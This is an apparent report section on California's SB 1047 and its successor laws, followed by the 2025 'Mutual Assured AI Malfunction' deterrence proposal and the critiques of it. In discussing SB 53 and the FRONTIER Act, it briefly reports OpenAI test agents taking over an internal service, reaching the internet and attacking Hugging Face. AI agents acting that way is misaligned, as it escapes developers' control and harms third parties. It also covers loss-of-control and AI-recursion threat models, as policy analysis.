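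In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic described the new bill as halfway between its own version and the original. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. This fell short of an endorsement, but it was more support than any of Anthropic's main competitors offered except Elon Musk's xAI. Others still opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly but said the bill still had "substantial problems".

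### Open-weight models and misuse by others

The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta's main objection was about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can't monitor or take back a model once it has published the weights, so critics thought the bill would make publishing them too risky for any large company.

Part of this worry came from a misunderstanding or from earlier drafts. The final bill required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies of a model it controlled, but many people thought every model would need a kill switch that worked on other people's computers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" on this point.

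The committee was less confident about modified models. The bill required the original developer to consider what other people might do to its model, but the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against everything fine-tuning might do to it. Fine-tuning a model takes far less data than training one. According to a leaked estimate that the committee cited, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A customer could begin to change the behaviour of OpenAI's models with about 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training.

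The change to "reasonable care" helped because developers no longer had to give an assurance that might be impossible. But if a future open model could really help someone make a virus, and anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards, a careful developer would have to keep the weights private. Meta would see this as a drawback of the bill, while for the sponsors it was much of the purpose. The sponsors seem right about a model that dangerous. It is harder to say how strong the evidence of danger must be before a company gives up on releasing a model that would mostly do good.

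The Chamber of Commerce argued more broadly that liability should fall on the person who meant to do harm, not on a developer who couldn't foresee it. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* similarly objected that an earlier version of the bill would make developers liable for actions beyond their control. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described the question of whether to blame the AI or its user as running through the whole debate.

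Calvin replied that the bill followed ordinary law. If a criminal could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch, the developer had not "materially enabled" the harm and would not be liable. This seems a fair answer to the objection about foresight, since a developer who takes reasonable care has met the standard. Punishing only the user also works badly for the worst crimes, because a lawsuit won't deter a cult member who wants to end the world but might deter the company that sells him a subscription.

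### Compute as a measure of danger

Critics also said that compute is a poor measure of a model's danger, since a large model might be harmless and a small one trained on biological data might be very dangerous. The committee partly agreed, noting that the European Union had set a threshold ten times lower and that in five years a model trained with 10²⁶ operations might not be worth testing.

In December 2024, soon after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the critics a good example when it released a model close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said that the final training run had cost less than $6 million. Although that figure leaves out earlier experiments, the model was still far below both of the bill's thresholds.

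The reply is that compute is a filter for deciding which developers must test their models for dangerous abilities. A rule that started with the abilities themselves would still need such a filter. Unlike danger, compute can be measured before a model exists, and the largest training runs are where new general abilities usually appear first. The filter also exempted nearly all companies. The Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* cited the $100 million threshold in response to the charge that the bill would crush start-ups.

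This is a good defence of using compute, but it doesn't justify the way SB 1047 used it. The bill had no way to cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous, and its fixed cost threshold would have exempted increasingly capable models as chips improved.

### State or federal law

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It argued that the federal government should set rules about national security, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California. A week earlier, eight Democratic members of Congress from California had told Newsom that they would support a veto of the bill as it then stood. In their letter, quoted by Pluribus News, they wrote that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

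Wiener answered that Congress had done nothing, and that companies couldn't escape the bill by moving because it applied to anyone who did business in California. The bill would not have applied where federal law overrode it, or to work for the federal government where its requirements strictly conflicted with federal ones. A single national rule would be better in principle, but in 2024 there was none to wait for, and OpenAI's argument would have been stronger if it had come with a federal bill.

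### Supporters, votes and polls

Researchers divided much as they had over the extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li, a Stanford professor who did much to make modern image recognition possible, argued that it would hurt universities and small companies, which rely on models that others release.

Some AI company staff disagreed with their employers about the bill. More than 120 employees of frontier AI companies supported it, according to the sponsors' joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The release also listed several large unions and over 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, as supporters. Musk also supported the bill, at a time when Hendrycks was advising xAI.

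The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. Sources differ on the later counts because California legislators can add or change their votes after the roll call. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* reported 41 to 9 in the Assembly on the afternoon of 28 August, while *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49 to 15. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives final tallies of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, which approved the amended version the next day. Overriding the governor's veto required two-thirds of each house, or 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. The final tally met that threshold in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly.

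The polls are harder to interpret. In their press release, the sponsors count "77% of California voters" among the bill's supporters. The figure comes from a survey CAIS commissioned, which asked about a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks. Most people will agree to safety tests if the question doesn't mention what they might cost. The Chamber of Commerce commissioned its own poll and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Its question included the warning that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that jobs might leave the state.

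The Chamber's question was the more misleading of the two, since a small start-up was very unlikely to train a covered model. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found support between 59% and 70% in three polls that summer. Californians probably liked the general idea, but few can have known much about the bill, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

### Newsom's veto

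Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he accepted much of the sponsors' case in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a law for California alone "may well be warranted", so he did not adopt OpenAI's argument that AI regulation should be left to the federal government.

His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, he argued, and the public might get a "false sense of security". His second was that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether people used the system to make important decisions or handle sensitive data. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing.

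Wiener replied that the governor was saying both that the bill didn't go far enough and that it went too far. He added that he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to change the bill.

Newsom's first objection is correct, but it is a reason to add other models later, not to leave the largest ones without rules. The second seems to rest on a different threat model. Regulating AI according to where people use it makes sense if the worry is a biased loan decision or a medical mistake. But someone trying to make a virus at home isn't using AI in a setting that any regulator would label high-risk, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control may not have been deployed at all, so the rules for these dangers have to apply to the model itself.

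The request for evidence is more reasonable. In 2024 no good experiments had measured how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, and the first large trial later found little effect. But the bill would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to test their models and keep the results.

TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to help develop "workable guardrails". The group's work led to the next bill.

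### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was based on the experts' recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Wiener's office. It also revives CalCompute, a plan from SB 1047 for a public computing cluster that researchers and start-ups could use.

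SB 53's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. The law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the $100 million condition, so it would cover both models in the example above. Anthropic publicly backed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. In KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Dario Amodei argued that other large companies could do the same testing that Anthropic already did while growing fast and making a profit.

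SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, whereas SB 1047 would also have prohibited some conduct. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's yearly audit, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and its checks on cloud customers.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have done, whereas SB 53 normally allows 15 days. Illinois also has its own law, SB 315.

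In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In their summary, the sponsors list the California, New York and Illinois laws among those affected. States could still regulate how people use AI.

The federal bill brings back several ideas that California had dropped:

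| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) | FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models or developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | Yearly for large developers |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
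| Power to stop a model | Developer must be able to shut it down, and a court can intervene | None | Commerce Secretary can suspend it for a limited time |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None |

The FRONTIER Act goes further than SB 1047 in one respect. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, first for 45 days and then for 90, after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have left this decision to the developer unless the Attorney General persuaded a court. But the federal bill provides no money for the office that would run the system, and an employee could be fired for reporting a danger.

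The Action Fund played a smaller part in later bills than in SB 1047. It did not sponsor SB 53, though the other two sponsors of SB 1047 did, along with a new group, the Secure AI Project. Its influence came mostly through people who had left. Calvin had moved to Encode (formerly Encode Justice), and Thomas Woodside, who co-wrote CAIS's 2023 paper on catastrophic risks, had co-founded the Secure AI Project. The Action Fund does not seem to have sponsored or drafted the New York, Illinois or FRONTIER measures either, and it now works mostly on other federal legislation.

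SB 1047's ban on using dangerous models would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test and the bill exempted reasonable evaluation. The duty to report might have mattered more. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services, so a report would have been due by 8 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have argued that the episode did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm.

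SB 53 is weaker here, because it counts a loss of control as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act, introduced within days of OpenAI's disclosure, removes that condition. Even so, an early report would have prevented the attack only if an official had understood what it meant and persuaded OpenAI to stop its tests within a few days.

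## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the 2025 deterrence proposal

Dan Hendrycks wrote about the AI race between countries in a March 2025 paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI system that could dominate it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and these threats could deter both. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

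Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The others are nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from rogue actors) and competitiveness (using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces).

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published the strategy under their own names, but it is reasonable to treat it as part of what CAIS and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund want. CAIS presented it in its newsletter. In an Action Fund statement, Varun Krovi called the strategy's recommendations "the boldest, smartest, and most implementable approach yet" and urged policymakers to act on them.

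### Three threats instead of four sources

The strategy is about superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They see three threats to national security as AI advances toward that level.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes three threats from advanced AI. The first is competition between states, since the only country with superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that no other country could match. The second is terrorism, because AI could give small groups the skills to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The third is loss of control, which could happen gradually as people hand over more decisions to AI, or suddenly if someone releases a dangerous agent or lets AI systems take over AI research.

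This picture is recognizably a descendant of the one that CAIS published in 2023, but some of the pieces have moved:

| Source of risk in 2023 | Where it went in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Mostly terrorism, by biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure. The deliberate release of dangerous agents moved to loss of control. |
| AI race | The race between states became strategic competition. The gradual handover of work to AI, which companies' rivalry encourages, moved to loss of control. |
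| Organizational risks | No heading of their own. Accidents come up under loss of control and under the safeguards that AI developers need. |
| Rogue AI | Loss of control |

The 2023 overview treated cyberattacks mainly as a matter for armies, but by 2025 Hendrycks and his new co-authors also thought a small group might carry out a serious one. The main concern about concentrated power also shifted, from a government or company using AI to dominate its own people to a state using AI to dominate other states.

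The treatment of organizational risks changes the most. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) used the Swiss cheese model, which stacks imperfect layers of defence, to show how a company could prevent accidents, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses it to show how to stop malicious use. The 2023 paper also used Challenger and Chernobyl to show how competent organizations can cause disasters without an enemy, but the main argument of the 2025 paper has no equivalent examples.

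This makes some sense in a strategy for states. If an American company were about to lose control of a superintelligence, the Chinese government would want to stop the project and would hardly care whether the cause was ambition or carelessness. But deterrence works on people who know what they are doing and can decide to stop. OpenAI's leaders did not know in early July 2026 that their agents were sharing messages and getting onto the internet, so a threat from another country could not have made them stop it. At most, fear of sabotage might have led the US government to supervise the company more closely beforehand.

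### Why a rival would want to interfere

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and all states if it loses control. For example, a country that built superintelligence a year before its rival and kept control of it could disarm the rival or dictate terms to it.

A rival's AI project is dangerous whether or not the rival is competent, so a country that is behind doesn't need to judge how good its rival's safety research is before deciding that it wants the project stopped.

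Promises don't help much either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and CAIS researcher Adam Khoja point out that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A superintelligence might develop missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear attack, so a state that relies on nuclear weapons for its survival could lose that protection without being attacked.

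A country that is behind in AI also has a reason not to wait, because its rival's lead could grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating loop. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion when the AI systems work with full autonomy rather than helping human researchers. A lead of a few months that might otherwise mean little could then become too large to close, a risk the 2023 overview had described for companies.

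Control is also most likely to fail during a recursion, because people would be checking very little of the work. MAIM therefore concentrates on recursions. A country could build chatbots, medical tools and even many military systems without giving its rivals the same reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even an ally would have good reason to worry about a recursion, because a failure would affect it too.

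The argument assumes that governments will take superintelligence seriously before anyone has built it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that states can't base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. They also say that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's technology or prepare ways to disrupt it, because that is their job even when the stakes are low.

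This argument is convincing for espionage, which is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if superintelligence is unlikely. It is less convincing for a missile strike on a country with nuclear weapons. A leader would need to be very sure of the danger before ordering a strike, and by the time the evidence was strong enough, the rival might have almost finished building superintelligence.

### From spying to air strikes

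A state that wants to stop a rival's project can begin with mild measures and turn to harsher ones if they fail. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one that runs roughly as follows:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, perhaps with the help of an insider, so that a training run fails or produces a disappointing model.
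3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or the power and cooling it depends on.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" says physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Training a large model is complicated and often goes wrong by itself, so a developer might not notice sabotage. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. For some time, Iranian engineers seem to have thought the machines were breaking down on their own.

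MAIM depends on attack being easier than defence, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it is. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground. They call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax". The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

A government could try to fix these weaknesses by building its data centre underground, but that would delay it in a race it wants to win. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and say it would be much harder to cool and refit with new chips. It would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction.

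### Whether the standoff already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues write in their paper's abstract that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers, but elsewhere in the paper that such a regime "may soon exist". TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal to a general audience, is even more cautious: "we expect it will become the default regime".

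These statements are easier to reconcile if we separate the ability to sabotage from deterrence. The ability very probably exists already. The United States, China and Russia all have skilled government hackers, and no AI company has shown that it could keep them out. This required no treaty, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by calling MAIM the default.

For deterrence to work, a government must also believe that its rivals are watching, that they would act, and that they would see its project as a reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a serious provocation. They expect this to change as officials learn what is at stake, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

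They also call the default "unstructured preemption" and want to make it more stable. Under it, a frightened state attacks when it thinks it must, without having told anyone beforehand where its limits are. So the part of MAIM that arises by default is the dangerous part, and states would still have to build most of what makes it a system of deterrence. The claim that MAIM "already describes" the world therefore seems too strong, at least for 2025.

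### What it borrows from nuclear deterrence

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM resembles MAD because in both, each side holds back because it knows it remains vulnerable. They hope for a similar stalemate that postpones superintelligence and prevents any state from monopolizing it.

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a country retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first, to stop a project before the project can harm it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the comparison with MAD as only a "pedagogical parallel" and say that the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI. They offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer analogy.

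They conclude from this difference that a country threatening sabotage doesn't need its own AI project to survive an attack, whereas a nuclear power needs weapons that will survive a first strike so that it can retaliate. They also argue that a nuclear power must know who attacked it, but under MAIM a state can be afraid to start a dangerous project without knowing which rival would sabotage it, and the saboteur may never be identified.

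MAIM also has a more modest aim than MAD. MAD has to prevent nuclear war for as long as nuclear weapons exist, while Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last for some years, until countries can move to an arrangement that they can verify. But nuclear deterrence has succeeded only because nobody has carried out the threat, while states may carry out the milder threats in MAIM quite often. Each act of sabotage would risk somebody misjudging the response.

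The two papers are not entirely consistent about rationality. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM, like MAD, depends on rational actors, so dangerous AI must stay in their hands. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja called it unhelpful to criticize MAIM for failing to meet assumptions such as rationality, since MAD has worked even when those assumptions did not fully hold. Deterrence can survive some irrationality, as they argue, but it won't stop terrorists, so the strategy also needs nonproliferation.

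The comparison with Iran also shows a weakness in the name. American sabotage of Iran's programme was not mutual, because Iran could do nothing comparable in return. MAIM would be mutual only if each major power could stop the others' projects. If one power learned to protect its data centres while the rest stayed exposed, it could race ahead and sabotage the others' projects.

### When the threat would be enough

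A simple calculation shows what this kind of deterrence depends on. The formula and numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Hendrycks or his co-authors.

Let G be what a state would gain if its project succeeded, and K what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the project, both compared with never starting. Let d be the chance that a rival detects the project in time and s the chance that sabotage then works. The chance that the project fails in this way is d × s, or ds, and the chance that it succeeds is 1 − ds. A state that cares only about the average outcome will go ahead if

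(1 − ds)G > dsK

If a rival has a 90% chance of detecting the project and an 80% chance of then stopping it, ds is 0.72, and the state goes ahead only if G is more than about 2.6 times K. If the chance of detection falls to 50%, ds is 0.4, and the threshold falls to about 0.67 times K. A state that stood to gain twice as much as it could lose would hold back in the first case and go ahead in the second.

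Detection therefore matters a great deal. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in CAIS's magazine AI Frontiers, argues that countries will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

The formula also assumes that a rival who detects the project always tries to sabotage it. If there is only a 70% chance that the rival tries, the chance of successful sabotage in the first case drops from 72% to about 50%. G then has to be only slightly larger than K for the state to go ahead.

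Rearranging the formula gives the reliability that sabotage needs. The state holds back if ds is greater than G/(G + K). That means ds must be above 91% if the state stands to gain ten times what it could lose, and above 99% if it stands to gain a hundred times what it could lose. These thresholds are a problem for MAIM, because a state might value world domination at far more than ten times the cost of some data centres.

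There are two ways to solve this problem. The first is to raise K. Threats at the top of the escalation ladder do this because a state would lose much more than its AI project, but they are also more dangerous to make and harder to believe.

The second is to lower G by taking loss of control into account. So far the formula has assumed that an undisturbed project brings only gains. Suppose instead that the state thinks there is a 20% chance of losing control, and that this would be as bad as success would be good. An undisturbed project is then worth 0.8G − 0.2G, or 0.6G. With ds at 0.72, G must now be about 4.3 times K before the state goes ahead, up from 2.6. If the state thinks losing control would be more than four times as bad as success would be good, the project isn't worth starting even if no rival interferes.

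So leaders who take the danger of rogue AI seriously are much easier to deter. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will consider only the possible gains and the chance of sabotage. The 2023 statement on extinction therefore has a role in the later strategy, because it tried to convince such people that the danger was real.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Most of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for stabilizing MAIM would affect one of these quantities or make a mistake less likely.

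*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the major powers agree on the steps of an escalation ladder and make it common knowledge that each side is prepared to take them. A state that knows what to expect is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on one data centre for the start of a war, and more likely to stop its AI project before its rivals escalate further. Covert sabotage is in some tension with this aim, because an attack that a developer mistakes for a software fault delays the project but gives no warning.

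*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states expand their ability to disable AI projects through cyberattacks, so that they don't have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles. In case they face that choice anyway, it suggests building large data centres far from cities. The superpowers put missile silos in remote places during the Cold War for the same reason.

A state also needs to tell a recursion apart from ordinary AI work. Otherwise it may attack a data centre that is only running a chatbot, or miss one that is running a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, carried out partly by AI systems. An AI inspector could look through a rival's code and report only whether it had found a violation, which would reveal fewer secrets than a visit by foreign engineers. They also suggest location verification, meaning technical or physical checks that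 an exported AI chip is still where its export licence allows. These measures would raise d with less reliance on spies.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaties, but that the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They don't think the limits have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion would clearly justify disruption, and they expect countries to clarify the other limits by talking to each other.

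*Superintelligence Strategy* advises states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. There is a Cold War precedent for this reasoning. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to attack. Similarly, a state that buries its data centres and seals them off gives its rivals a reason to act before the work is finished.

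MAIM is in tension with the 2023 overview and SB 1047, which both called for AI companies to guard against foreign governments' hackers, because it relies partly on those hackers being able to get in.

The two aims are partly compatible. Good security could keep out criminals and terrorists while still letting a superpower monitor an AI project and, if necessary, sabotage it. Inspections could eventually replace some of the spying. But a company can't easily secure itself against one kind of hacker and not another, and foreign spies who can reach a model can also steal it. A stolen model helps a rival catch up, which may steady the balance between two states but also gives one more government the system.

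### Why not a Manhattan Project or a moratorium

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States build artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such a programme would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

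*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a US government project that would gather chips and leading researchers at a compound in the desert. The compound would be easy to spot by satellite and to hit with missiles. Many of the best AI researchers in America are Chinese nationals, so the project would have to exclude much of the talent it needed or accept a greater risk of spying. Above all, China would understand what the project was for. The plan works only if China does nothing while the United States either gains permanent superiority or loses control of the AI it builds.

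The paper's argument seems strongest when applied to a government that announces a crash programme to dominate its rivals, because the announcement tells them what it intends. The analogy with the Manhattan Project also fails at an important point, because Germany and Japan had no practical way to stop that project.

An international version of such a project, like the one the 2023 overview proposed, would avoid part of the problem. In 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors mentioned the idea only briefly and said that policymakers had shown less interest in it.

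*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which countries would stop developing AI either immediately or when tests showed that models had gained dangerous abilities. Armed forces want some of those abilities, so a test showing that a model is extremely good at hacking would give a general a reason to continue, even though it might persuade a safety researcher to stop. If countries can't check whether their rivals have stopped, each will suspect the others of working in secret and carry on. The paper argues that a treaty alone would not change this, because some states would break it unless others were willing to use force.

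This argument is aimed at voluntary moratoriums and is much weaker against one that states could verify and enforce. MAIM resembles an enforced moratorium on a single activity. If it works as intended, no country dares to begin a recursion, and superintelligence comes later than it otherwise would. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying this when they argue that wary rivals would accept a halt only if they could detect and prevent violations. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to build the means of verification, which they would never build if they simply trusted one another.

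The remaining option is to leave AI developers alone and hope for the best. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss it because it would do nothing to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists or prevent a recursion.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last forever. They hope that countries will grow richer from ordinary uses of AI and see more to gain from getting along. Once tensions had eased, several countries could supervise a slow recursion together, accepting only a very low level of risk and agreeing beforehand on how to share the benefits. If everything goes well, the strategy would lead to the kind of recursion it was designed to deter, though no state would pursue it alone or in a hurry. They say much less about how rivals who have spent years preparing to sabotage one another would come to trust each other enough to run such a project together.

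## Objections to deterrence by sabotage, and the replies

By mid-April 2025, about six weeks after Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), three groups had criticized it in detail: researchers at RAND, a large American research institute; two analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank; and the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. All three took seriously the worry that a country might react violently if a rival came close to building superintelligence, but they doubted that threats of sabotage would make the world more stable.

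The magazine AI Frontiers published a fourth critique in August and a defence of MAIM by Hendrycks and Khoja in September. CAIS funds the magazine and Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief, so he was answering his critics in his own publication. But the magazine had also given a lot of space to the August critique, which is one of the best arguments against his position.

The critics mostly ask whether MAIM could work as deterrence at all. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis draws on the academic literature for seven conditions that successful deterrence has to meet:

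1. A state can't do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate clearly where the line is.
4. They can believably carry out their threat.
5. They would believably be willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain.
7. The state pays enough attention to costs and benefits.

He thinks MAIM struggles with most of these, and that its worst problem is the lack of clear red lines that a rival could monitor.

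### Seeing how far a rival has got

The critique in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Jason Ross Arnold, is that spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and total computing power but are much less likely to notice a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning from less data. Any of these could matter just as much. When China's DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

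The American government might therefore miss a real breakthrough. Or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project.

False alarms could be common even if the spies were good at their jobs. Suppose a country watches 40 large data centres, and one of them is running a recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. The spies have a 90% chance of recognizing the real recursion and a 5% chance of mistaking each of the other 39 data centres for one. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.95 false ones (39 × 0.05), so about two alarms in three will be false. These numbers are invented, but false alarms tend to outnumber correct ones when people search for something rare.

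Arnold adds that monitoring would have to cover at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign observers, but they are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. A country that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information about how far behind it is. And spies sent to monitor a rival's progress could also steal its secrets, so the rival can't tell which they are there to do.

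Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem with the race to superintelligence in general, not with MAIM in particular. Countries that couldn't see what their rivals were doing would be frightened even if nobody had proposed MAIM, which at least recommends inspections.

MIRI had already pointed out a difficulty with the inspections. Under the original strategy, the threat of sabotage gives a country the leverage to demand them. But a country can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, so it needs the inspections before the threat will work. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, which Abecassis compares to blackmail.

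Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM didn't create the visibility problem. But under MAIM, governments would act on what they think they see, which makes each mistake more harmful. Their position is stronger on algorithms. The recursion Hendrycks describes would involve thousands of AI systems working at once, so it would probably need a very large data centre even if a clever algorithm had made it possible. A satellite can find the building, but without inspectors or very good spies, nobody outside can tell whether the chips inside are doing AI research or answering users' questions.

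### What would trigger the sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike, so the United States could approach superintelligence too gradually to give China an obvious moment to act. Strategists call this salami slicing, because no single step seems worth fighting over.

Moving the line back to dangerous abilities doesn't solve the problem, because AI systems tend to improve at many things together. A company that builds a better programming assistant will probably also get a better AI researcher. Companies often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. As MIRI points out, a red line around dangerous abilities would have to rule out a lot of ordinary AI development, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow.

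Hendrycks answers that the recursion itself is the red line. Soon after the strategy came out, he wrote on X that one example would be thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, which rivals could detect and disrupt.

Writing with Khoja, Hendrycks goes further and denies that deterrence needs precise limits. They observe that courts use words like "reasonable" all the time, and people still obey the law. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, gives a military example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew NATO would not respond.

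Statements from Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 suggest how hard this line would be to apply. Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

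None of this is a recursion under Hendrycks's definition, because people still direct the research, but it looks a lot like salami slicing. A rival that tolerates 26% will find it hard to explain why it objects to 40%. A company could also keep a person in charge of approving the AI systems' proposals, and so stay within what is permitted long after that person had stopped contributing much.

The figures slightly weaken the objection about observation, since Anthropic published its number and nobody needed to spy to learn it. But companies would probably stop publishing such numbers if a high one might provoke an attack.

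MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to see, and a country that stayed behind such a line couldn't get close to superintelligence by accident, though everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of AI. Abecassis also recalls that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. So MIRI accepts the use of force but thinks that under MAIM it would come too late.

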